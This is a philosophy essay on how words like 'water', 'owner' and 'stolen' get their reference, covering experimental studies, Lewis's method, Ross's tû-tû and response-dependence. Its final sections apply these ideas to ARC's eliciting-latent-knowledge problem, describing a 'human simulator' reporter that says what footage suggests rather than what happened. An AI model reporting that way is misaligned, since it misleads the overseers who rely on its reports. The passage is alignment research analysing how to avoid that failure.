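Psychologists, and more recently some philosophers, have asked ordinary speakers about cases like Twin Earth. Their answers pose problems for the causal-historical theory of reference even with "water" and "cat", which its defenders treat as easy examples.

### Tea, salt water and a robot cat

In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people how much H₂O various liquids contain. *Water is and is not H2O* (Tobia, Newman and Knobe 2017) reports that participants put tea at 91 percent and salt water at 83 percent. Yet people presumably call salt water a kind of water and don't call tea one, which suggests that the share of H₂O alone doesn't decide what they count as water.

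A causal theorist can answer that people choose names that help the listener. A guest who asks what is in her cup wants to hear that it is tea, but she would agree that it is mostly water. Malt's result therefore shows that chemistry doesn't determine what people call a drink, but it leaves open whether "water" stands for H₂O.

Two years later, Nick Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton tested how people respond to discoveries like the ones Putnam had imagined. In one story, a pet called Tibby turned out to be a robot controlled from Mars, and participants judged whether statements about her were true. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* reports that only 58 percent of the answers in one experiment, and 76 percent in the other, matched the predictions of the causal-historical theory. Many participants also gave the same verdict on a statement that Tibby was a cat and on a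 statement that she wasn't. Braisby and his colleagues concluded that "cat" is ambiguous, with one sense that depends on the animals' underlying nature and another that depends on what people believe about them.

Jussi Jylkkä, Henry Railo and Jussi Haukioja replied in 2009. Jylkkä's *Concepts and Reference* (2008) uses a case in which *all* cats turn out to be robots to explain the difference between strict externalism and the view that "cat" is ambiguous. On the strict externalist view, cats have existed all along and have always been robots. If "cat" is ambiguous, cats existed in one sense but never existed in the other, which requires a mammal.

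Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja let participants say that a word applied in one way but not in another, by choosing "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no". Only 17 percent did. They also asked participants who changed their answer after a discovery whether their first answer had been correct and whether it had been justified. Someone who calls the first answer justified but incorrect treats the discovery as showing what the word had applied to all along, as Putnam expected Archimedes to do. The researchers took their two experiments to support the strict view.

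### Water in one sense but not in another

Other researchers, who began with words for jobs and roles, found many more people who wanted to say both yes and no. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman described a person who paints for a living but cares only about the money. Participants agreed that this person was in a sense an artist, but also that, if you think about what it really means to be an artist, this person is not truly one.

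Knobe and his colleagues call these dual-character concepts because each has two sets of criteria. One set is concrete, such as having a certain job, and the other concerns the values that the job is supposed to serve. Someone who runs a laboratory but ignores every result he dislikes meets the concrete criteria for being a scientist, though people may deny that he is a true scientist. Such cases differ from borderline ones. A beanbag may be only sort of a chair, whereas the painter fully meets one set of criteria for being an artist and completely fails the other.

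Tobia and colleagues asked whether words for natural kinds work this way too. They recruited 600 people online and gave each of them one story about gold, a tiger or water on Twin Earth. In half the stories the thing looked and behaved just like ours but had a different underlying makeup. In the other half it differed from ours in both respects. Participants then chose the statement they most agreed with. It could say that the thing was gold (or a tiger, or water), that it was not, or that it was in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, was not truly gold at all. These are the answers of the 391 people who passed two comprehension checks:

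| Thing on Twin Earth | It is | It is not | In one sense it is, in another it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Water, same appearance | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Gold, different appearance | 11% | 69% | 19% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Water, different appearance | 4% | 81% | 15% |

Putnam held that the lookalike liquid on Twin Earth simply isn't water, and only a quarter of the people who read his water case agreed. But few people ignored the underlying nature. Adding the last two columns, 79 percent accepted at least a sense in which the liquid wasn't water, and for gold the figure was 94 percent.

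The third statement was long and rather leading, with its instruction to think about what it "really means" to be water. That may be why so many more people chose it than chose the bare "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" of the 2009 study. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because far fewer people chose the statement when the thing also looked different. More seriously, about a third of the participants failed the comprehension checks. When Tobia and colleagues put those people back into the analysis, appearance still made a difference, though a smaller one.

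In a further experiment, people gave more weight to underlying properties when the setting was scientific. The version published in 2020 adds that they gave more weight to superficial properties in a legal setting. This fits the idea that people always have both criteria available and the situation determines which one they use. A chemist asking whether there is water in a flask and a hiker asking whether there is water at the next hut may need different answers about XYZ. An honest AI reporter would have to know which of them was asking, or give both answers.

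The comparison with "artist" also limits what we can conclude from the third answer. People say that a mercenary painter is "not truly" an artist without supposing that artists have a hidden nature that scientists could discover. So if they said that some contract was "not truly" a contract, they might be thinking of an ideal of fair dealing rather than a hidden nature.

Haukioja has since found evidence against the strict view he defended in 2009. In the three experiments he and his colleagues report in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), appearance and underlying nature were both central to how ordinary speakers decided what belongs to a natural kind. The more a new sample resembled the familiar ones, the more willing people were to use the word for it. This sliding scale differs in detail from Tobia and colleagues' account, which gives the word two separate senses. On either account, though,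 people consider more than whether a sample shares the nature of the paradigms when they apply "water".

### Answers in people's own words

Michael Devitt, who defends the causal-historical theory, thinks that many of these experiments measure the wrong thing. Some ask people directly what a word refers to or whom a speaker is talking about. Devitt and Genoveva Martí object that being able to use a word doesn't make anyone an authority on how it refers, much as a good cyclist may be unable to explain how a bicycle stays up. Small changes in the wording of such questions can also change the answers considerably. Toorman and Haukioja's experiments in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style* also suggest that participants' answers in the standard tests for names, which use stories modelled on Kripke's Gödel case, never tracked what the tests were supposed to measure.

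Jylkkä defends the use of intuitions. Suppose someone hears that gold turns into a gas when it gets hot enough, and judges that the gas is still gold. Jylkkä points out that this person is classifying something, as people do all day. He adds that such judgements must help to determine what "gold" refers to, since otherwise they couldn't be evidence about it. The first point is good, but the second doesn't follow, because something can be evidence about a fact without helping to determine it, as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature of a room.

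Devitt's alternative is to study what people say when they use the word themselves. In *The Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt and Porot (2018) tested names by elicited production, giving people a story and having them write about it in their own words, and by asking true-or-false questions. They count the true-or-false questions as tests of usage, because calling a statement true is in effect asserting it, but as imperfect ones, because the experimenter chose the words. The results went decisively against classical description theories of names. Even when the statement favoured descriptivism, 95 percent of answers for the name Tsu Ch'ung Chih and 81 percent for Ambiorix went against that view.

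In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Brian Porter admit that they hoped to get the same result for a natural kind. Their story concerns the catoblepas, which medieval scholars described as a kind of bull with scales, poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. No such animal has ever existed. In the story, historians discover that the scholars had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. The causal-historical theory implies that catoblepas are real, because they are wildebeest, while a description theory implies that there were never any catoblepas.

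Eighty people read the story and wrote what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Thirty wrote as if the animals were real and 23 as if they had never existed. Devitt and Porter discarded the other 27 answers as unclear or irrelevant. One of the discarded answers was that catoblepas were actually wildebeest, so there was no such thing as a catoblepas.

Devitt and Porter then gave new participants true-or-false questions. Of the 38 participants shown the statement that catoblepas were real animals that people had falsely described, 34 called it true. Of the 40 shown the statement that catoblepas did not really exist, 33 called it true. Average confidence was above 8 out of 10 in both groups. Finally, 62 people judged both statements, one after the other, and 31 of them contradicted themselves.

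Devitt and Porter concluded that their participants were not competent with the word "catoblepas", rather than that it had two meanings and people picked whichever one made the statement in front of them true. The participants' explanations gave no sign that they had noticed two meanings, and people choosing between meanings should have been less sure of themselves. Devitt and Porter blame tests like their own for using unfamiliar words and fantastical stories. They also gave up the idea that one theory fits all words for natural kinds, and now think that the causal-historical theory is probably false of many such words as most people use them.

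It is reasonable to distrust answers from people who met a word two minutes earlier. But anyone who sets these results aside for that reason should also give less weight to Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth, which is a more fantastical story than the one about the catoblepas. Ordinary conversation is not much help either. Shaun Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon, who devised the original catoblepas story, point out that a remark about the water behind the Hoover Dam is true whether "water" refers by description or by underlying nature. The two theories give different answers only in unusual cases, and people find those cases confusing.

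### Raccoons, coffeepots and bottles

The clearest experimental contrast between natural kinds and artifacts comes from the psychologist Frank Keil's 1989 transformation studies. Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had dyed black with a white stripe and fitted with a sac of smelly liquid, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. Most five-year-olds thought it was now a skunk, but by the age of nine or ten most children said it was still a raccoon. Keil also described a coffeepot that someone had cut up and rebuilt as a bird feeder. Children of all ages agreed that it had become a bird feeder.

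We would expect this if children come to believe that animals have a hidden nature but never believe it of coffeepots. Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that the maker's successful intention takes the place of a hidden nature for artifacts, an idea Thomasson later built into her own account. It explains why the rebuilt coffeepot is a bird feeder, since whoever rebuilt it meant to make one. It also explains why, in Jylkkä's example, an abstract designer chair can be a chair even if it is too flimsy to sit on.

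In 2000, Susan Gelman and Paul Bloom tested whether adults and children as young as three consider how an object was made when they name it. One of the objects was a newspaper in the shape of a hat. People were more likely to call it a hat if they heard that someone had folded it on purpose, and more likely to call it newspaper if they heard that it had got that shape by accident. The object looked the same in both cases, so the difference came from what people were told about its history.

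Malt and Steven Sloman think that artifacts have no essence, not even a maker's intention. In a study they published with colleagues in 1999, speakers of American English, Argentine Spanish and Mandarin Chinese named the same 60 household containers. English speakers mostly called 19 of them jars and 16 bottles. Spanish speakers used *frasco* for 28, and Chinese speakers used *píng* for 40. English speakers used seven names for the whole collection, Spanish speakers fifteen and Chinese speakers five. Yet the three groups largely agreed when they sorted the containers by similarity.

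This strongly supports Marconi's view that most artifact words are family names, with boundaries that differ between languages. Bloom could reply that a manufacturer in Buenos Aires intends to make a *frasco* and one in Boston intends to make a jar. Even if so, the intention can't explain what the word applies to, because the manufacturer has to know what people call a *frasco* to intend to make one.

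James Genone and Tania Lombrozo made the most direct comparison between kinds of word in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012). They tested both natural kinds and nominal kinds, such as bachelors, whose members need share nothing beyond meeting a definition. In two experiments, people's judgements depended both on the descriptions a speaker associated with a word and on the causal history of how the speaker acquired it. The same individuals used both sorts of information, so the mixed results did not come from some people relying only on descriptions and others only on causal history.

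Genone and Lombrozo found no reliable difference between the natural and the nominal kinds. Defenders of the causal-historical theory could take this as evidence that causal history matters even for words for kinds without a hidden nature, but it is equally evidence that descriptions matter for words for kinds with one. The older children in Keil's experiments did treat raccoons and coffeepots differently, so some contrast between natural kinds and artifacts remains. It looks more like a difference in how much weight people give to hidden properties than a division between two ways of referring.

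### Three ways to defer

Most of these studies ask people to classify things. Philippe De Brabanter, a linguist, and Bruno Leclercq, a philosopher, are more interested in what would make people change their minds. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, distinguish three kinds of deference:

- *Deference to experts' definitions.* Burge's patient defers in this way to doctors about "arthritis".
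- *Deference to common usage.* No experts define "game", so someone who is unsure whether the word covers a pastime relies on how people in general use it.
- *Deference to the nature of the thing.* Someone who says "water" means whatever that stuff really is. Nobody can consult a liquid, so in practice this person defers to the scientists who know most about it, and to future scientists more than to present ones.

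People can also decline to defer to others about what a word means. Two parents arguing about whether their son is a geek, for example, may each rely on their own understanding of the word.

Experts play different roles in the first and third kinds. Leclercq (2020), in *Naturalité de la catégorisation sémiotique*, explains that if lawyers fix the meaning of "contract" by convention, only their present definition counts now, and a later change will apply only from then on. Chemists don't set the meaning of "water" this way, so what they later discovered already affected whether statements people made about water in 1750 were true.

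De Brabanter and Leclercq suspect that some people treat "contract" more like "water". In *Proposition d’une enquête empirique sur les intuitions « externalistes » des locuteurs* (2019), they imagine a person who exchanges spoken promises with an acquaintance and then learns that lawyers recognise a contract only if there are documents or witnesses. Unlike Burge's client, who gave way when the solicitor corrected her, this person replies that a contract is a real social phenomenon, made of mutual commitments, which the lawyers have described badly.

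They planned a survey in French to find out how common such attitudes are. In the 2019 version, participants first sort pictures of a chair, a bookcase, a piano, a rug and a telephone by how clearly each is a piece of furniture. Participants then see further information and may sort the pictures again. The information about common usage is that 90 percent of American students in a 1975 study listed chairs when asked for types of furniture, while 3 percent listed rugs. The information from experts is a dictionary definition. For information about the nature of furniture, participants imagine that a future science of furniture has concluded that household appliances are not furniture in the proper sense.

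By the end of 2020 the survey covered 16 French nouns, including the words for contract, marriage, rape, planet and medicine. Leclercq describes how it works. Participants rate statements such as "A rug is a piece of furniture" on a five-point scale from completely true to completely false. Next they choose one of four kinds of information:

- a list of features, to help them spell out their own understanding of the word;
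- figures on how 300 other speakers rated the same statements;
- the current definition in a specialist dictionary or encyclopedia;
- news of research that challenges this definition and may lead to a new theory.

After participants receive the information they chose, they can revise their ratings. Those who do must say whether the information taught them more about what the word meant or drew their attention to a different meaning. The choice of information is supposed to show the kind of deference. On this reasoning, someone who asks for the new research and then changes a rating is deferring to the nature of the thing.

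The main question about social words is whether they behave like "bird". De Brabanter and Leclercq (2020), in *Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism*, name "summer", "contract" and "rape" as words to compare with it. People might withdraw the statement that an emu is a bird if they learned that future biologists had good reason to exclude emus. *Empirical investigation of indexical externalism about “social-kind” terms*, from later the same year, gives a parallel item about whether touching a stranger's breast without consent is rape. If future discoveries changed people's judgments about what counts as rape as much as their judgments about emus, De Brabanter and Leclercq would conclude that people treat rape as something with a nature that research can uncover.

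Only the design of the survey is public. The survey was being pre-tested in early 2020 and was still under way that September. In an abstract for a talk, Leclercq and De Brabanter (2023) say their investigations show that the account of "gold" extends to words from the social sciences and everyday language. They give no figures and cite only their work from 2019, the year of the proposal.

The figures may not settle the question when they appear. A participant who hears that a future science of furniture has excluded telephones could take this as a discovery about furniture, or take the scientists to have the authority to redefine the word. The same problem arises with "rape", which legislatures have redefined many times. Someone who revises a rating after hearing about future research may simply expect the law to improve. The follow-up question distinguishes learning about a meaning from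 switching to another one, but not a discovery from a new convention.

People can also use a word as if a hidden nature determined what it applies to, even when there is no such nature. Nick Haslam, Louis Rothschild and Donald Ernst found in 2000 that people tend to think of race, ethnicity, gender and disability as if hidden features made someone a member of the group. Jylkkä doubts that this is enough to make such words refer as "water" does. He thinks that a person with every outward mark of being white probably could not fail to be white because of some unknown gene. If a survey found that speakers used "contract" just as they use "bird", it would show that they expect contracts to have an underlying nature, but no survey of speakers can show whether contracts have one.

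## Can a word's role in rules and reasoning fix its reference?

If contracts have no hidden nature, something else has to determine what "contract" applies to. The philosopher David Lewis developed a method for scientific terms and for words like "pain". It starts from what people believe about a thing and takes the word to refer to whatever fits those beliefs. Because the method doesn't need a hidden nature, it might also work for "owner" and "wrong".

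### The detective's story

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) explains the method with a detective who tells everyone gathered in the drawing room of a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic at 11:17 on Tuesday night, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names and know only what the detective says about them. Suppose they then find out that the whole story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people. It follows from the story and the facts that X is Plum, so nobody has to decide to treat them as the same person.

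For any word, the method has three steps:

1. Join the accepted statements that contain the word into one long sentence, T.
2. Replace the word with a variable, x, leaving alone the words people already understand.
3. Look for something that makes the result true. If exactly one thing does, the word refers to it.

In symbols, for a word t:

*t = ιx T[x]*

This reads "t is the only x such that T[x]". Philosophers call the weaker claim that at least one thing fits, *∃x T[x]*, the Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who proposed it in 1929. If T contains several new words, as the detective's story does, we replace them all with variables at once and look for a set of things that together fit T.

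The method can fail in two ways. If nobody fits the story, "X" refers to nothing, like "the moon of Venus". If two different trios fit it, Lewis thinks "X" again refers to nothing, like "the moon of Mars", since Mars has two. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he contrasts this with Rudolf Carnap's view, on which the names would refer to one of the trios without anything settling which. Lewis's test is whether people who discovered that two trios fit would call the story false or true. He also notes that adding detail to the story makes it less likely that two trios fit, but more likely that none does.

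A word can refer to something that doesn't fit its role perfectly. If the detective got the time wrong and should have said 11:37, the story is strictly true of nobody, yet Y is still Peacock. Lewis therefore lets a word refer to whatever comes nearest to fitting, provided that it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. He thinks this idea is easy to understand but admits that it is hard to analyse. For everyday words, he requires only that *most* of the accepted statements be true. If there were three, any two would be enough. Lewis (1997), in *Naming the Colours*, adds that much of what people accept is tacit, so there may be no sharp line between statements that are essential to a word's role and those that aren't.

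This is a form of descriptivism, but it tolerates error and doesn't require any one speaker to be able to state the description. It can even cover natural kinds. If people accept that gold is whatever substance the familiar samples are made of, that statement becomes part of T.

### Who owns the bicycle?

Here are some things people accept about owners:

- Someone who buys a thing from its owner becomes its owner.
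- An owner can lend a thing and still own it.
- Taking a thing without its owner's consent doesn't make the taker its owner.
- An owner may sell the thing and may stop other people from using it.
- Someone can own a thing without anybody knowing it.

To apply the method, we replace "owns" with a variable for a relation, R. The result begins, "There is a relation R such that someone who buys a thing from whoever bears R to it comes to bear R to it", and continues through the list. Ownership is whichever relation makes this true, or nearly true.

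Suppose Ana buys a bicycle and lends it to Ben. A much better candidate for R than possession or reputation is having acquired the bicycle in a way the law recognises and not having lost it in such a way since. Possessing the bicycle can't be R, because Ben now possesses it and may not sell it. Being generally taken for the owner isn't R either, since Ben might convince everyone that the bicycle is his when it isn't.

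Even this candidate needn't fit the list perfectly. Many people would add that nobody can become an owner by buying from a thief. That was false in England until January 1995, because someone could become the owner of stolen goods by buying them in good faith in certain open markets between sunrise and sunset. The word "owner" still applied to people in England before the law changed.

The method also works for legal systems that differ from ours. By Lewis's definition, in each possible situation a word names whatever fills the role in that situation. This seems wrong for "water" to anyone who shares Putnam's intuition, since XYZ fills the role of water on Twin Earth. But it seems right for "owner", because a society with other ways of acquiring things still has owners, even though different facts make someone an owner there.

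### Ross and the word "tû-tû"

The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued in *Tû-tû*, published in Danish in 1951 and in English in 1957, that "ownership" refers to nothing. Brożek (2015) reconstructs the argument in *On tû-tû*. Ross's example is an invented tribe, the Noît-cif of the Noîsulli Islands ("fiction" and "illusion" spelled backwards). Anyone there who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû. Anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification and is unfit for combat and hunting.

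That makes six rules, three for becoming tû-tû and three for what follows. Without the word, the tribe would need nine, because each of the three offences would need its own rule about purification, about combat and about hunting. In general, if there are *p* conditions and *n* consequences, a linking word lets *p + n* rules replace *p × n*. With three conditions and only one consequence, the word would add a rule, making four instead of three. With ten ways of acquiring a thing and twelve rights that follow, 22 rules replace 120.

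Ross held that "ownership" links buying, inheriting and winning a bet to the rights to use, sell and give away, just as "tû-tû" links certain offences to purification, and that it stands for nothing further. Suppose "tû-tû" stood for having committed one of the offences. Then the rule that whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû would mean only that whoever eats the chief's food has committed one of the offences. If it stood for being subject to purification, the rule that whoever is tû-tû must be purified would mean only that whoever must be purified must be purified. And if it stood for the offence in one rule and the consequence in the other, nobody could validly infer from the two rules that whoever eats the chief's food must be purified.

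Brożek replies that the same argument would strip almost any word of its reference. Suppose lions, tigers and albino animals are totem animals, and people must worship totem animals by sacrifice. By Ross's reasoning, "totem animal" refers to nothing, although Ross assumed that it refers to certain animals. Even "food" would lose its reference in a tribe with a rule that people must share food. Brożek suspects that Ross confused what a word means with what it applies to. That would be much the same mistake as Moore's in the open question argument, because the emptiness of a rule shows at most that two expressions would have the same meaning if the word were defined as the offence. Even without that definition, the word might still apply to exactly the people who committed the offence.

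Brożek also thinks that linking words help people decide new cases, as well as saving space. Suppose someone kills an animal that isn't a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. No rule covers this, but the elders can see that it resembles two of the ways of becoming tû-tû, and will probably order a purification. Similarly, legislators who first considered intellectual property could adapt the law of ownership instead of starting from nothing. The word's role guides such decisions but doesn't dictate them, since another council might have accepted only the listed ways of becoming tû-tû.

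### Is a role without an occupant enough?

Suppose Ross is right that nothing corresponds to "owner" beyond the ways of acquiring a thing and the rights that follow. Then two relations are tied, in Lewis's terms, as candidates for what "owner" refers to. Ana has acquired the bicycle in a way the law recognises, and she has the rights that the law attaches to acquiring it that way. Either relation makes the accepted statements true. Zambon, in *Property*, favours something like the second, defining property as a set of permissions, duties and the like that regulate relations between people in connection with goods.

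Under Lewis's strict rule, a tie leaves the word with no reference. But this tie is harmless while the law is working, because the same people bear both relations to the same things. "Ana owns the bicycle" is true on either reading, so a reporter can honestly assert it without finding a third thing called ownership.

One of the two relations can hold without the other. After a revolution, a family might still hold the deeds to a house it bought in the approved way, but no court will help it keep strangers out. There may be no settled answer as to whether the family still owns the house. The reporter could state the two facts separately, and most people who asked would learn what they needed.

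In Ross's story, the islanders think of tû-tû as a dangerous force or infection that threatens the whole community. If that belief is central to what they accept about tû-tû, nothing comes close enough to fitting the word, and nobody is tû-tû. Even an anthropologist who thinks the tribe's rules are nonsense could still truthfully say that, by those rules, a man is tû-tû and must undergo purification. Likewise, the question "Who owns the diamond?" usually calls for an answer according to local law.

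### Moral words as a network

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit extended Lewis's method to ethics in *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* (1995), and Jackson developed the view in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). He calls the statements people accept about morality *folk morality*. Some link ordinary descriptions to moral words, such as the statement that killing someone on purpose is usually wrong. Some link moral words to one another, such as "rights" to "duties". Others link moral judgements to motives, such as the statement that people who judge an act right usually have some desire to do it. Jackson replaces all the moral words in these statements with variables at once, and identifies rightness as the property that stands in the relations the statements give for "right".

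Unlike Boyd's theory, this one doesn't need a property to have regulated people's use of the word. But the accepted statements conflict. Many people accept both that it is wrong to kill an innocent person and that it is right to do whatever leads to the fewest deaths. When killing one innocent person would save five, these can't both be true. Lewis's method allows a few statements to be false but doesn't specify which, and which one we reject here may determine whether "wrong" stands for a property of consequences or one of duties.

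Jackson answers that the relevant network is *mature* folk morality, which is what people's present views would become after as much criticism and debate as possible. He thinks people expect such debate to end in agreement but concedes it might not. Different groups would then have different mature moralities and, to that extent, would mean different things by moral words. Horgan and Timmons replied in *Analytical Moral Functionalism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (2009) that this brings back their old problem, because the Earthling and the twin still seem to disagree about the killing.

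Laura and François Schroeter raise a difficulty for everyday words generally, which Haslanger (2009), in *Language, Politics and "The Folk"*, applies to "race". The statements that fix a word's reference must be detailed enough to single something out, yet every competent speaker is supposed to accept them. What all speakers of English agree on about race is probably too little to single out anything. Even "apples are edible" could turn out false, Haslanger points out, since a grower might breed a poisonous one. A follower of Lewis can reply that this would be one false statement among many true ones. That reply doesn't help with the first difficulty, because people who disagree about race don't share a long list of statements from which to drop one.

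More than one candidate can also fit a word's role equally well, as colour words show. Lewis observes that one could define red as the surface property that typically causes experiences of red, and experiences of red as the typical effect of seeing red things. These definitions are circular. Replacing both terms with variables removes the circularity but leaves only the claim that some surface property typically causes some inner state, which green and the experience of green satisfy equally well. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith called this the permutation problem and argued that it also threatens moral words if people explain them mainly in terms of one another.

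The obvious remedy is to add examples, such as that ripe tomatoes are red or that torturing people for fun is wrong. This brings examples back into the theory, but here they help choose between candidate properties, and the theory doesn't assume that they share a hidden nature. If several candidates still remain, one could appeal to reference magnetism, which favours the more natural property.

Ralph Wedgwood concentrates on the part of a word's role that helps people decide what to do. In *Conceptual Role Semantics for Moral Terms* (2001), he draws on the familiar view that rules of inference give logical words their meaning. The rules for "and" allow one to infer both A and B from "A and B", and to infer "A and B" from the two together. The word then stands for whatever makes these rules valid. "Better" has a similar rule, by which a person who accepts that one option is the better thing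 for her to do, all things considered, is inconsistent if she doesn't prefer it. On Wedgwood's account, "better" stands for whichever relation between options makes it correct to form preferences by this rule.

If the Earthling and the twin both use a word in this way, it refers to the same relation on both planets, so they really disagree, which is a clear advantage over Boyd. But the account presupposes facts about which preferences are correct. If two incompatible ways of choosing were equally correct, two relations would fit the role. The account also covers little of moral language, since someone can call an act cruel, or admit that it harms somebody, without having settled what to do.

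### When the role itself should change

Lewis's method accepts the role a word already has. Some philosophers ask what role the word *ought* to have, and call improving that role conceptual engineering or amelioration. Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*, distinguishes two forms. In epistemic amelioration, people come to understand the same category better, for example when they learn that poverty takes different forms in old age and in childhood. In semantic amelioration, the word comes to cover different things.

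Haslanger argues that a concept can survive a change in what it covers. Scientists have redefined the metre at least six times since 1798 to make the unit more stable and precise, sometimes altering its length very slightly. We can reasonably say that they kept the concept and corrected it. Her more controversial example is marriage. Some same-sex couples lived as married couples, and their communities recognised them as such, before the law did. Haslanger suggests that "marriage" could come to cover these couples and still express the same concept, because the larger group has the same place in social life as the smaller one had.

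In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argues, as Haslanger reports it, that nobody knows enough about what gives ordinary words their meaning to change it on purpose, and that nobody could control it anyway because it depends partly on how people used the words in the past. He also doubts that a concept has a function by which to judge it. "Salmon" is useful for talking about salmon, and "freedom" for talking about freedom, but people talk about freedom to promote it, to undermine it and to make fun of it.

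Haslanger agrees that philosophers can't control the process, though they can take part in social movements that change how people live and talk. On the second point, she replies that things have functions relative to a system, as the heart pumps blood in the circulatory system. But people choose which system to examine. Marriage has served to organise the care of children, and by Haslanger's account it also helped keep white American women out of skilled work between 1870 and 1922. Reformers who care about different functions will improve the concept differently, so they can't work out what it should cover from function alone.

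Even if a concept stays the same when it is improved, an answer that uses the improved version may not address the question someone asked. Suppose that in 1990 the law gives a spouse certain rights, so a hospital clerk asks whether two women are married. They have had a wedding in front of their friends, which makes them married by the improved concept but not under the law of the time. If someone answered "yes", the clerk would learn something about what the law should have been but would probably draw a false conclusion about what it was.

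If an improved concept classifies a case differently from the concept the asker is using, it answers a different question, unless the asker means to defer to the improvement. This doesn't happen with epistemic amelioration, which keeps the category the same, but it easily could with "owner". Someone might argue that tenants who have lived in a house for thirty years ought to count as its owners, but a buyer who asks who owns the house wants to know who can sell it.

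Moral questions are often different. Someone who asks whether eating meat is wrong rarely wants a summary of what people currently accept. If Jackson is right, the question was about the mature role from the start, so an answer based on today's folk morality might not answer it.

### Finding the role in an unfamiliar model

In ARC's easy case, a translator could find the diamond by searching the predictor's points of space. "Owner" may not correspond to anything so compact, because what the predictor represents about Ana's bicycle could be spread over a shop's records, what she said to the seller, and the habits of courts and police. Under Lewis's method, the translator looks for a structure, however scattered, that stands in the right relations to other structures. Since people explain "own", "sell", "lend" and "steal" partly in terms of one another, the translator has to find occupants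 for all of their roles together, as the detective's listeners look for a trio and not for X alone.

The listeners already understood "attic" and "murder". A translator lacks that advantage if the predictor also has no variables for people and agreements. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* warns that anyone who tried to define new terms using only words for observations might well find several things that fit. A reporter that shared only camera footage with its users would be in roughly that position. The mathematician Max Newman described the extreme case in 1928. If any collection of pairs of things counts as a relation, then a relation with almost any structure exists, as long as there are enough things. The translator therefore has to exclude arbitrary constructions, perhaps by requiring that a structure help produce the predictor's forecasts.

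Even then, the predictor probably also represents who people *think* owns the bicycle, since this explains who asks whom for permission to ride it and whom the police believe. This rival structure fits most of what people accept about owners, so a translator that doesn't require a complete fit might choose it, and would then be ARC's human simulator. Only a few statements rule it out, such as that someone can own a thing without anybody knowing it, and that a forged receipt doesn't make anyone an owner. Everyday cases seldom test these statements, so engineers would have to deliberately give them extra weight.

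## Can the judgement of informed people fix what a word refers to?

A forged receipt may convince people that someone owns a bicycle, but they would change their minds if they learned of the forgery. This suggests another replacement for hidden natures, based on what people would say if they knew the facts:

*W applies to x if and only if suitable people, in suitable conditions and knowing the relevant facts, would apply W to x.*

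Philosophers worked out rules like this mainly for colours and values. The rule doesn't require thefts to share a nature, or even a feature that an outsider could describe in neutral terms, but it needs some account of who the suitable people are and how they come to know the facts.

### What the owner would say if she knew

Suppose an employee swaps the vault's diamond for a glass copy and nobody notices. The owner sees what looks like her diamond in the footage and says it is safe. ARC's human simulator would give the same answer. But if she knew that the employee had taken the real diamond home to sell without anyone's permission, she would call it stolen. By the rule above, "stolen" is correct even if she never finds out.

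Both answers depend on predicting the owner's judgement, but the simulator predicts what she would say if she knew only what the footage shows. A reporter that predicts what she would say if she knew the facts also has to use the predictor's representation of where the stone went.

ARC wanted something similar. In the online discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, a commenter writing for ARC said that the AI should in some sense answer as people would if they "knew what was really going on". The commenter warned that the phrase might mislead, because it meant little more than the answer people would give if the sensors were working as intended. Questions about a diamond should need no further deliberation.

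A working camera would have shown the employee pocketing the stone, but not whether the owner had agreed, so someone would have to tell the imagined owner about that. If the predictor has no variables for people or agreements, the reporter must be able to translate "nobody agreed to this" before it can work out what an informed person would call stolen. Informed judgement can therefore help with some words only if the reporter can already use others.

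### Whether judgement makes it so

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989 for concepts such as red. Pettit (2005) explains the idea in *Response-Dependence Theories*: something is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. A similar statement seems true of squares, since they look square to normal people who see them clearly. In *Response-Dependence*, Yates (2008) uses red and square to explain a distinction due to Crispin Wright. People's judgements about squares merely reflect which things are square, whereas their judgements about red things may help to determine which things are red. Plato raised the same question in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love all and only the pious acts because those acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

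A word may apply to exactly the things informed people would apply it to, either because they can recognise what it refers to or because their judgement helps to fix what it refers to. Jewellers who knew all the facts would apply "diamond" to diamonds and nothing else, but only because they would know about the crystal lattice. Their judgement is excellent evidence that a stone is a diamond, but it doesn't make the stone one. With "delicious", informed people's judgement probably does help to fix what the word refers to. "Stolen" is a mixture, at least in English law. Whether the owner consented doesn't depend on what anybody would later say, but whether an employee who took something was dishonest depends partly on what ordinary decent people would call dishonest, so their judgement helps to make the act a theft.

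If informed judgement is only evidence that a word applies, everyone could know all the other facts and still be wrong about whether it does. That would be impossible if their judgement made the word apply. David Enoch argued in 2005 that this creates a puzzle for people who think idealised judgement makes things valuable. If human responses make things valuable, it is unclear why we should want the people responding to be well informed. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, a flat battery wouldn't matter, since whatever the watch showed would be right.

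One answer is that speakers already treat ignorance as a reason to withdraw what they said. When the owner learns about the glass copy, she thinks she was wrong to call the diamond safe, not that it was safe until she found out. The rule therefore gives authority to a judgement she would accept as a correction. This explains why her ignorance matters, but it also fits the view that she discovered a fact that didn't depend on her.

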